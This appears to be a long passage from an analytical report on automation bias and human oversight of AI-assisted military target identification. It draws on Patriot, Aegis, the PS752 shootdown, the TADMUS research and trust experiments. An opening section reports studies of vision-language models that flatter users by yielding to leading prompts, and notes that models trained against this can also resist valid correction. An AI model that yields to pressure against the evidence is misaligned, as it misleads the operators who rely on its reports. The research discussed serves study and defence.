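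A model can be right to change its answer because of what a user tells it. *HumblePRM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when they should, collects images that have two plausible readings and contain nothing to decide between them. In one, a small drone carries a wired module with a red digital display, which could be a hobbyist's sensor or a timer on a bomb. Context has to decide such a case, so a model should give more weight to the bomb reading if the user reports a credible threat. It should also say that the picture fits both readings and that its answer rests on the user's report.

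### Neutral prompts and alternative explanations

The simplest remedy is to leave the suggestion out of the prompt. Experiments on leading prompts usually use a neutral question as the baseline, so neutral wording removes the effect they measure, though not any expectation the model acquired in training. The excavator models called safe scenes hazardous even when the user had not suggested a hazard. When the suggestion is already in the prompt, software can sometimes reduce its influence. *PENDULUM* describes Leading Query Contrastive Decoding, which adjusts how the model chooses its words, without retraining, so that it relies less on the leading cue.

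*Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested giving the model selected key frames from the video to tie its answer more closely to the evidence. This reduced the rate of sycophancy by 22 percent in the best case. Directly changing the model's internal activations worked better. Frame selection could backfire in surveillance if the software chooses frames by their relevance to the question. A question about explosives would bring up frames showing a package, but might leave out the one showing a child.

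Developers can also train a model to resist misleading users, but *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* warns that the model may then resist correction as well. The sensor operator over Kunduz was in the position of a user with a correct objection. Testers therefore need to measure both how often a model gives up a right answer under pressure and how often it accepts a valid correction, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the first measure.

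Asking a model for alternatives has less direct experimental support, but it is worth trying. A question such as "What else could this be, and how common is that?" would prompt the model to make an estimate that neither the Kabul nor the Kunduz investigation describes anyone making. However, a model can produce an innocent explanation for anything, including a real attack. A fair test would include both real threats and harmless scenes, and measure whether asking for alternatives reduces false alarms by more than it increases misses.

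The analysts in Kabul could not forget the warning once they had heard it, but an operator can give the video to a fresh copy of a model without mentioning a threat, save its description, and only then compare that description with the intelligence. This works only if every detail of the first prompt is neutral. A caption or file name that calls the car "target vehicle" would reveal the expectation.

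## When operators trust the machine

A description from a fresh copy of a model can correct an analyst who expects to see a bomb, but only if the analyst considers it without accepting it automatically. An analyst who believes whatever the model writes may replace their own errors with the model's.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice even though other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give a better result.

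Automation bias can also lead operators to do nothing. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a white trailer against a bright sky, and according to Breaking Defense, neither did its driver. Kahn and colleagues, who compared Patriot with Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call this kind of failure an error of omission, and following a machine's wrong advice an error of commission. They also describe a case without time pressure, in which the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because people trusted faulty accounting software over substantial evidence that it was wrong.

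### How much reliance is right

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) defines trust calibration as the process of adjusting one's expectations of a machine's reliability. But average reliability is a poor guide, because machines do much better on some cases than on others.

Suppose an operator and a machine each label an aircraft as friend or enemy, and their errors are independent. If the machine is right with probability *r* and the operator with probability *h*, then when they disagree the machine is right with probability

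*r*(1 − *h*) / [*r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*)].

An operator who is right 70 percent of the time should usually defer to a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, because the machine will be right in 79 percent of their disagreements. But the same machine may be right only 60 percent of the time about jets descending towards their own airfield. It would then be right in only 39 percent of disagreements about those jets, and the operator should overrule it. To know when to defer, the operator must be able to tell these cases from the rest.

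Sometimes operators are right to rely on a machine completely. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot. Kahn argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But the launch example favours the machine. Catapult launches are much alike, so engineers can test the computer on nearly the same task it will face in service. They can't do this for a system that has to identify aircraft in the next war.

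### Monitoring without practice

Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. Early studies he worked on supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

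The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic operation. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, though outside scientists disputed how many missiles Patriot had stopped, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In the years that followed, the Army cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

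In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this course, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley therefore has reason to feel vindicated, which may bias his account, but he put his warning in writing 11 years before the shootdowns.

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment when the job consists of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching for a rare failure over long periods, and that automation also deprives them of the practice they need to deal with one. They notice the problem late and then take time to work out what is going on.

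Air France Flight 447 shows how automation can leave pilots out of practice. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew, who almost never had to fly without its protections, stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. Igor Cherepinsky, an engineer who ran an automated helicopter programme, told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to automate something, they hand control back to a person, even if that person has no chance of success. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

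Patriot training before 2003 made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The Army taught crews to carry out procedures correctly and quickly, and certified them on that basis. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the crew. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience it could mean little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

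A crew is useful only to the extent that it rejects false labels more often than true ones. In the earlier Patriot example, the invented classification criteria produced about nine true missile labels and 41 false ones. If the crew approves all 50, it adds nothing, and 18 percent of its targets are real missiles. If it rejects one label in ten at random, that share stays the same and about one real missile gets through. If it approves all the true labels and rejects four out of five false ones, just over half of its targets are real.

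Hawley's claim fits the two shootdowns better than the 2003 campaign as a whole, in which Patriot crews were probably less passive than he suggests. Almost all the ghost missiles disappeared before anyone fired, perhaps partly because crews waited, though nobody seems to have counted how often they did.

Requiring human approval did not always protect aircraft either. According to the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

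Hawley credits the Army with accepting afterwards that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees how to query a doubtful classification. But when he wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left the operating crews before becoming really proficient. He admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for this kind of monitoring. If no amount of training is enough, the claim about inadequately trained crews applies to every crew, and part of the remedy has to be changing the machine or reconsidering the decision to use it.

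Commanders can also trust a machine too little. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. It may have been the right decision, since aircraft were flying constantly and few missiles remained a threat, but in a heavy missile attack it could have been disastrous.

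### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The CSET comparison is an attempt to separate the machine's effect from the organisation's. Patriot and Aegis offer similar levels of automation. Operators of either can identify each track by hand, let the software identify tracks, let it also pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it.

The two services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so manually even when the automation is on. Navy training also stresses that they are personally responsible and that the equipment can be wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human, and conclude that neither rules out disasters.

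That conclusion is sound, but the contrast between the services is less clear than it seems. The evidence cited for the Navy's scepticism includes a warning in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be "functioning improperly". But according to the same passage, sailors who were short of time and could not get a correct reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this instruction treats a possible equipment fault as evidence of an attacker.

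A month after CSET published the comparison, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy jet over the Red Sea while its crew wrongly believed that their IFF and data link were working. The Navy had taught its sailors to doubt the equipment, but this crew still trusted it without knowing its condition. Telling a crew that their IFF has failed is much more useful than a general warning that IFF sometimes fails.

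The *Vincennes* fits the comparison poorly too. The CSET study states that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civil aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the same and treats the shootdown as people rejecting a machine's correct output. Rear Admiral Fogarty's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis correctly recorded a civil transponder code and a climb. Captain Rogers had heard that the aircraft was a descending F-14, so more trust in Aegis would not have helped unless someone had also told him what it had recorded.

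Even with the facts corrected, a handful of disasters can't show which approach is safer. Patriot units in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft overhead, while Aegis cruisers mostly protect ships at sea. A fair comparison would require counting the tracks each service identified correctly under similar conditions.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

An obvious way to improve reliance is to tell operators how often the machine is right. Researchers at Defence Research and Development Canada tried this with an automatic target detector for soldiers. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researchers told soldiers the detector's reliability, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it was to pick out a soldier rather than a civilian. The soldiers then decided when to shoot.

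Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the magazine that participants detected targets much better with the aid than without it. Those who knew about the detector's bias were also more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Ideally they would have corrected for it. If an aid tends to label people as soldiers, its "soldier" label is weaker evidence than its "civilian" label, so an operator who knows about the bias should be more reluctant to accept a "soldier" label. The participants' behaviour may still have been sensible if the bias matched the mix of targets in the experiment.

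Knowing the average reliability also does not tell an operator which answers are wrong. Suppose a person who is otherwise guessing learns that an aid is right 80 percent of the time, and so follows it in 80 percent of cases chosen at random. With two possible answers, the person will be right in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent

of cases, compared with 80 percent from always following it. Overruling the machine pays only if the operator has some evidence about the case at hand.

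Experiments with trained personnel tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of how poor visibility and an unreliable identification aid affect a foot soldier's decision to shoot, used only twelve soldiers. With so few people, the study could easily miss a modest effect of reliability. Later researchers have obtained much larger samples by testing students and members of the public instead.

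### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 university students in a laboratory and one with 423 Americans online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers also showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

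The robot's advice was random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Across all the trials where it disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent among the students and from 65 to 41 percent online. The loss over the whole task was about half as large, because people almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with them.

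Holbrook and colleagues consider this a strong tendency to overtrust AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But that would have been hard. A student who is right 72 percent of the time would agree with an independent robot that is right 90 percent of the time in

0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 68 percent

of trials. There were only 12 trials and no feedback on accuracy. Exactly six disagreements in 12 are about 2.2 times as likely from a random robot as from this excellent one, so the participants had very little evidence that anything was wrong.

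The experiment therefore shows that people will trust a machine with no track record on a matter of life and death, but not that they will ignore clear signs of failure. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it made sense given that belief, but the belief was wrong. The robot had told them it could be wrong, which evidently did little to lower their opinion of it.

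Some of their behaviour was more discriminating. They changed their minds more often when they had been unsure or when their first answer had been wrong. They were also more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

People may be much warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following its advice blindly, though it may have influenced them more than they realised. Greater wariness of moral advice is still plausible, because image recognition looks like a technical skill at which a computer might excel. Identifying a target can involve both technical and moral judgement, and an officer who would never let software decide whether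 a strike is justified may still accept its label for a building without much thought.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft under a time limit. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

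The main result is that the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent among people with the least, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

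The curve measures how often people changed their answers, though, and a change can be an improvement. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 53 percent right, barely better than guessing between two options. The advice was right about half the time. Following it does no harm on average to someone who is guessing, so changing 25 percent of answers is not in itself worse than changing 16 percent. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

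A smaller analysis by Horowitz and Kahn provides better evidence. It looked at people who had done badly during practice, and counted only the answer changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. People with more background were apparently better at judging when to take advice. Education and interest in technology may explain part of this, because AI background wasn't randomly assigned.

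The survey's average of 23 percent includes rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. The advice contradicted people in only about half of the rounds, so when it did, they may have changed their answers up to 46 percent of the time. The gap between them and Holbrook's participants, who reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, may therefore be smaller than it first seems.

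### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. The researchers compared these 236 with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Public sample | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
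| Countries | Nine | United States |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI knowledge score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last two rows cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

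The 45 percent figure for aversion is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce only about 1,560 trials with advice before any were excluded. The paper reports 1,592, about twice as many as expected if half the advice agreed with the first answer. The percentages therefore seem to include trials in which the participant and the AI already agreed. Someone who was right, received correct advice and sensibly kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice, which would make the figure a very poor measure of aversion.

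The finding on automation bias holds despite this problem. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18 percent of the time and cadets 8 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The confidence intervals do not overlap. Cadets' initial answers were also correct more often, so wrong advice had more opportunities to mislead them. But the cadets' result rests on just 20 trials in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

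The reason the cadets did better is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, and adjusting for five practice rounds may not fully remove that advantage. They had volunteered, too, and had three more years of public experience with chatbots behind them. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to test cadets before and after it, or give it to only some of them.

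The description of the adviser influenced the cadets more than it did the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Among the public, the rates were almost equal. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is reasonable when they are true, but in this experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard from their superiors that the system was reliable. A cadet who relies on official assurances may be in the same position, unless the assurances specify the conditions in which the system was tested.

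### Fluent explanations

A language model can add a paragraph of reasons to the kind of symbol that Patriot showed its crews. CSET's *Trusted Partners* notes that much of the research on trust concerns older automated systems and notably less concerns AI. Most of the evidence on how such explanations affect operators is therefore indirect.

In Holbrook's second experiment, two versions of the robot spoke to participants and reacted to their choices, while a third displayed its verdict in a text box. People deferred to the talking versions in 68 and 69 percent of disagreements, and to the text box in 65 percent. The talking robots said things like "I don't agree" without offering any evidence about the picture, so conversation alone made random advice slightly more persuasive. The effect was small, but it came from stock phrases that a current language model could easily improve on.

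Giving reasons for a machine's output might help people notice errors, or it might make the errors more convincing. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective measures against automation bias get people to engage critically with the output and check it independently. It also found that explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

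Whether an explanation helps depends on how much more it persuades people when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and operators without explanations accept 70 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
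|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 85% | 82% |

In this case, explanations reduced algorithm aversion but increased automation bias. A developer who measured only how often operators agreed with the model when it was right would report a clear success. But when accepting a "hostile" label may lead to a shot, six more wrong acceptances could easily outweigh the gain in correct ones.

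A model's explanation is weaker evidence than a colleague's independent observation. The same network produces the label and the reasons, so an error in reading the image can affect both.

Whether the operator can check an explanation matters more than how well it reads. In the aircraft task, the operator can glance at the picture to test a statement that the wing tips are square, but a statement that the aircraft "is consistent with known hostile types" names no feature to check. If an explanation refers to a feature hidden by cloud, the operator can check only whether the model should have been able to detect it, which is still worth doing.

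### From a survey to a crew in combat

None of these experiments included the long wait that General Vane described. Participants worked for perhaps 15 minutes and knew that every picture required a decision. A Patriot crew may watch a screen for weeks without seeing a missile. The two aircraft-identification surveys also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could act.

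The results could be too optimistic because the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and armed forces would hardly field a machine that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. A crew whose system has been right a thousand times has good reason to trust it and little practice in noticing its errors.

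Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues mention earlier research on planning healthy meals in which making people think for themselves reduced overtrust in AI, but their own participants still deferred to the machine most of the time. Patriot crews usually saw the computer's label before they had formed any view of the track, so they had even less basis for questioning it.

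Real crews have advantages too. They know their equipment, can talk to each other and other units, and train for far longer than five practice rounds. A wrongful shot has consequences for them that a survey can't reproduce, and fear of those consequences might make them more careful or more willing to let the machine decide. West Point cadets will become officers, but many console operators are enlisted soldiers with different training. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing them next.

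Operational tests, in which real crews use the real system against simulated threats, come closer to combat. Hawley reports, without saying how often, that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

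## Deciding under time pressure

Crews often have very little time to work out what is wrong in a situation nobody planned for. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to judge Flight 655, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile operator fired at an airliner 43 seconds after he began to assess it.

### The shootdown of flight PS752

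Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 left Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport at 6:12 a.m. An Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at the plane, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. The dead included 55 Canadians and 30 permanent residents of Canada, according to *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement by Canada's Transportation Safety Board (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021).

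Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. In March 2021, its accident investigators published a final report that blamed a chain of errors by the launcher's operator and treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside its scope. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) appeared three months later. It drew on classified intelligence, but Canada had no access to the witnesses or the launcher's recordings. Canada was also preparing to seek reparations, so it had an interest in showing that the fault went beyond one man.

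About four hours before the flight, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation and put its air defences on their highest alert. One unit west of Tehran had an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force, said the air-defence network had warned all units several times of incoming cruise missiles. No American attack came, but the false warnings gave the operator a reason to expect one.

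| Local time | Event, mostly according to Iran's final report |
|---|---|
| 4:54 | The launcher moves 100 metres, after which its heading is wrong by 105 degrees |
| 6:07 | The crew switches it from standby to operation |
| 6:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator begins to assess the aircraft and classifies it as a threat |
| 6:14:19 | He reports it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
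| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | The aircraft's flight data recorder fails as the missile explodes |
| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The wrong heading rotated everything on the operator's screen by 105 degrees. The airport lay to the southeast, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees, so the aircraft appeared to the southwest, at about 240 degrees, in the direction of Iraq. It was flying northwest, at about 315 degrees, but would have seemed to be flying northeast, at about 60 degrees, towards Tehran.

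However, the launcher's radar could also measure height and speed, which a heading error does not affect. An airliner just after take-off climbs steadily and flies more slowly than most cruise missiles. Experts whom the Government of Canada consulted made the same point about the climb, though they did not know how precisely this launcher showed height. The aircraft's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may send its queries in a different frequency band from civil transponders. If so, the aircraft could not have answered, and the lack of a reply was not evidence that it was hostile.

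Hajizadeh said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". According to Iran's own timeline, he spent 23 seconds on the aircraft before reporting it and waited another 20 seconds for an answer. He still had reason to hurry if he believed the aircraft was a cruise missile, because a missile flying at 250 metres per second would cross 12 kilometres, the shorter of the SA-15's quoted ranges, in 48 seconds.

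According to the final report, the operator concluded that the target was a threat after hearing nothing from the centre. But the centre would have told him to hold fire if it had recognised an airliner and to shoot if it had recognised a missile, so its silence suggested a broken link and gave him no information about what the target was. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes an earlier Iranian report as saying that, under the procedure, operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no command "are not authorised to fire".

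The operator fired the second missile 30 seconds after the first. Many armed forces fire two missiles in quick succession and then assess the damage, but he apparently fired one, saw that the target was still flying, and fired again. The pause gave him a chance to reconsider, but he seems to have used it to check whether he had hit the target, not whether it was hostile. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped either missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. The second missile's effect is uncertain because the launcher recorded a failure but video appears to show an explosion.

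### What Canada disputed

Canada accepted the core of Iran's account. Its team thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval and no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. This agreement makes Iran's account somewhat more credible, because Canada had strong reason to report an order from above if it had found one.

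The Government of Canada did not believe that the launcher had been on standby for over an hour while Iran's air defences were on their highest alert. It also questioned why moving 100 metres would upset the heading, since crews do not normally need to realign the system after such a short drive.

Four other airliners left the airport between the alleged move and PS752's departure. If the radar was on, they too would have appeared to come from Iraq. The operator should have reported them, and his superiors, who supposedly had the civil flight data, should have noticed that the directions were wrong. Canada concluded that they had very likely missed many chances to correct the heading.

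This is plausible, but it is partly inferred from procedures that Iran says it had, and Canada did not publish the intelligence that supports it. It also doesn't explain why the operator fired at the fifth airliner and not at the first four. Perhaps the link worked earlier and the centre cleared each flight without asking why it seemed to come from Iraq. Or perhaps Iran's story about standby is true, and PS752 was the first aircraft the operator saw. The launcher's recordings might settle this, but Iran did not share them.

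Canada also could not confirm that the operator ever sent the message that reportedly failed. Hajizadeh had mentioned jamming or a clogged network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming but thought an overload was the likely cause if there was an outage. It noted that an outage should have affected other launchers too, but Iran had not reported this.

Canada's strongest objection concerns decisions made by the missile operator's superiors, who had four hours to halt departures, compared with the operator's 43 seconds. Iran rated the risk of misidentifying aircraft near the Iraqi border as high and cleared four air routes there of traffic at about 5:15. It rated the risk around Tehran as low and kept the airport open, even though it had put missile launchers on high alert nearby. Its only precaution for departures from Tehran was to require military approval. PS752 received clearance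 to start its engines about 20 minutes before the first missile, so part of the military knew that the airliner was about to leave. No public evidence shows that anyone told the launcher's crew.

### Error, trust and time

The chance of a wrongful shot at a harmless object is the chance that the system labels it hostile, multiplied by the chance that nobody corrects the label in the time left. Correcting it takes two steps, because someone has to doubt the label and then finish checking it. Let *e* be the chance of a wrong label, *d* the chance that someone doubts it, and *c* the chance that a person who doubts it finishes the check in time. If every uncorrected label leads to a shot, the chance of a wrongful one is

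*e* × (1 − *d* × *c*).

Suppose the system mislabels 1 percent of harmless objects, and 80 percent of checks finish in time. A crew that doubts only one wrong label in ten will fire at 0.92 percent of harmless objects. Unlimited time would reduce this only to 0.90 percent, because the crew seldom starts a check. A crew that doubts nine wrong labels in ten will fire at 0.28 percent, and unlimited time would reduce that to 0.10 percent. Extra time therefore helps a crew much more if it doesn't trust the machine too readily.

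If Iran's account is right, the SA-15 operator did try to check, so *d* was not the main problem. The check failed because the link was down, and he would not have got an answer by waiting another minute. But in that minute he might have seen that the aircraft was climbing and not attacking anything.

People who estimate this risk may be tempted to measure how often the system is wrong, measure separately how often crews fail to correct errors, and multiply the two averages. That would be valid only if the two rates were unrelated. If *u* is the chance that an error goes uncorrected, the correct average is

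mean(*e* × *u*) = mean(*e*) × mean(*u*) + cov(*e*, *u*),

where the last term, the covariance, is positive when both rates rise in the same situations.

For example, suppose nine out of ten objects appear in routine conditions and one in ten appears during a surprise.

| | Share of objects | Wrong label | Error uncorrected | Wrongful shots per 10,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 |
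| Surprise | 10% | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Averages multiplied | | 0.59% | 6.9% | 4 |

The true total is about 30 wrongful shots per 10,000 objects, more than seven times the figure calculated from the averages, and nearly all of them happen during surprises. The numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. An object that appears suddenly at close range gives the software fewer measurements to classify it with and the crew less time to react.

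The alert in Tehran could have worked the same way. Because of it, the launcher was moved to a new position, where its heading was wrong, and the operator received warnings of cruise missiles. The alert also generated the message traffic that may have overloaded the network he needed to check his judgment.

### What the Navy learned from TADMUS

After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how experienced officers handled fast, ambiguous scenarios in a simulator with the Navy's existing displays. The officers confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever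 they learned later. These errors closely resemble those on the *Vincennes*, which suggests that its crew was not unusually careless.

The programme also studied how commanders assess situations and choose actions. In 87 percent of the exchanges of information they used for assessment, they matched events to patterns they already knew, and in 12 percent they built an explanation for something unfamiliar. Rules of engagement prompted 94 percent of their choices of action. An officer who works this way can decide quickly, but may choose the wrong response if a harmless aircraft fits a familiar pattern of attack.

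The researchers built a decision-support system to help with both kinds of thinking. It left the decisions to the officers and mostly rearranged data the ship already had. One panel plotted a track's height and distance over time, so officers could see at a glance whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. If an aircraft was considered a threat only because it was assumed to be armed, for example, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look.

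Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the new displays and two without. With the displays, they identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify a track's speed, height or identity. Observers found the commanders using the displays in 66 percent of their one-minute checks.

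These gains are useful, but they mostly concern misses, and the *Vincennes* disaster was a false alarm. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues don't report how many wrongful shots teams took with and without the displays. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay provocative steps such as issuing warnings or aiming a radar at an aircraft, but they found no difference.

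The scoring in the display experiment adds some doubt. It rated the teams' actions with a modified version of the team performance index, and Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe getting raters to agree on the index as a "major challenge".

Johnston and colleagues also describe the training. All the programme's courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so they chose a set lasting 5½ hours. It began with two and a half hours of computer exercises on decision-making and half an hour on teamwork. Teams then spent two and a half hours running scenarios and leading their own debriefings, in which they had to recall specific things they had done well or badly. Of the 77 learning objectives in the programme's research, only 11 concerned managing stress, and the researchers gave priority to the other 66. They evidently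 thought a crew would cope with stress best by becoming good at the task.

One exercise shows how rules can leave less time to decide. In the Persian Gulf, the rules of engagement required a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. By then, the aircraft was often close enough to fire. Inexperienced students often handled this badly, so instructors paused a replay at the critical moment and had the team plan what to do next time. The team could then make part of the decision in advance.

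The final experiment, still under way when Johnston and colleagues wrote in 1999, was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the displays and the training with eight that had neither. They cite earlier studies in which the training and the displays each improved performance under stress. But their own comparison could not easily separate the two effects, because only five pilot teams had used the displays without the training.

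### Advice under a time limit

The experiments on military advice in the previous section do not show how time pressure affects trust in AI, because they mainly compared groups of people or kinds of adviser. Researchers would have to give people the same advice under different time limits to measure that effect.

Such an experiment would be easy to misread, because deferring more under pressure can be sensible. Suppose an AI model is right 80 percent of the time at any speed, and a person with half a minute to look is right 90 percent of the time. By the formula for disagreements, the model will be right in only 31 percent of them, so the person should usually overrule it. With three seconds to look, the same person might be right 60 percent of the time. The model would then be right in 73 percent of disagreements, and the person should usually defer.

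A fair test would therefore measure, at each time limit, how often people accept right advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice. If a shorter limit raised acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 80 percent, people would catch only 20 percent of the AI's errors instead of 60 percent, and *d* × *c* in the formula above would fall by two-thirds.

The test should also let participants ask for more time or decline to answer. The operator in Tehran was supposed to hold fire when he could not reach his superiors, and an experiment that forces participants to choose "friend" or "enemy" before a timer runs out cannot show whether they would do the same.

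### Reviewing a thousand targets in a day

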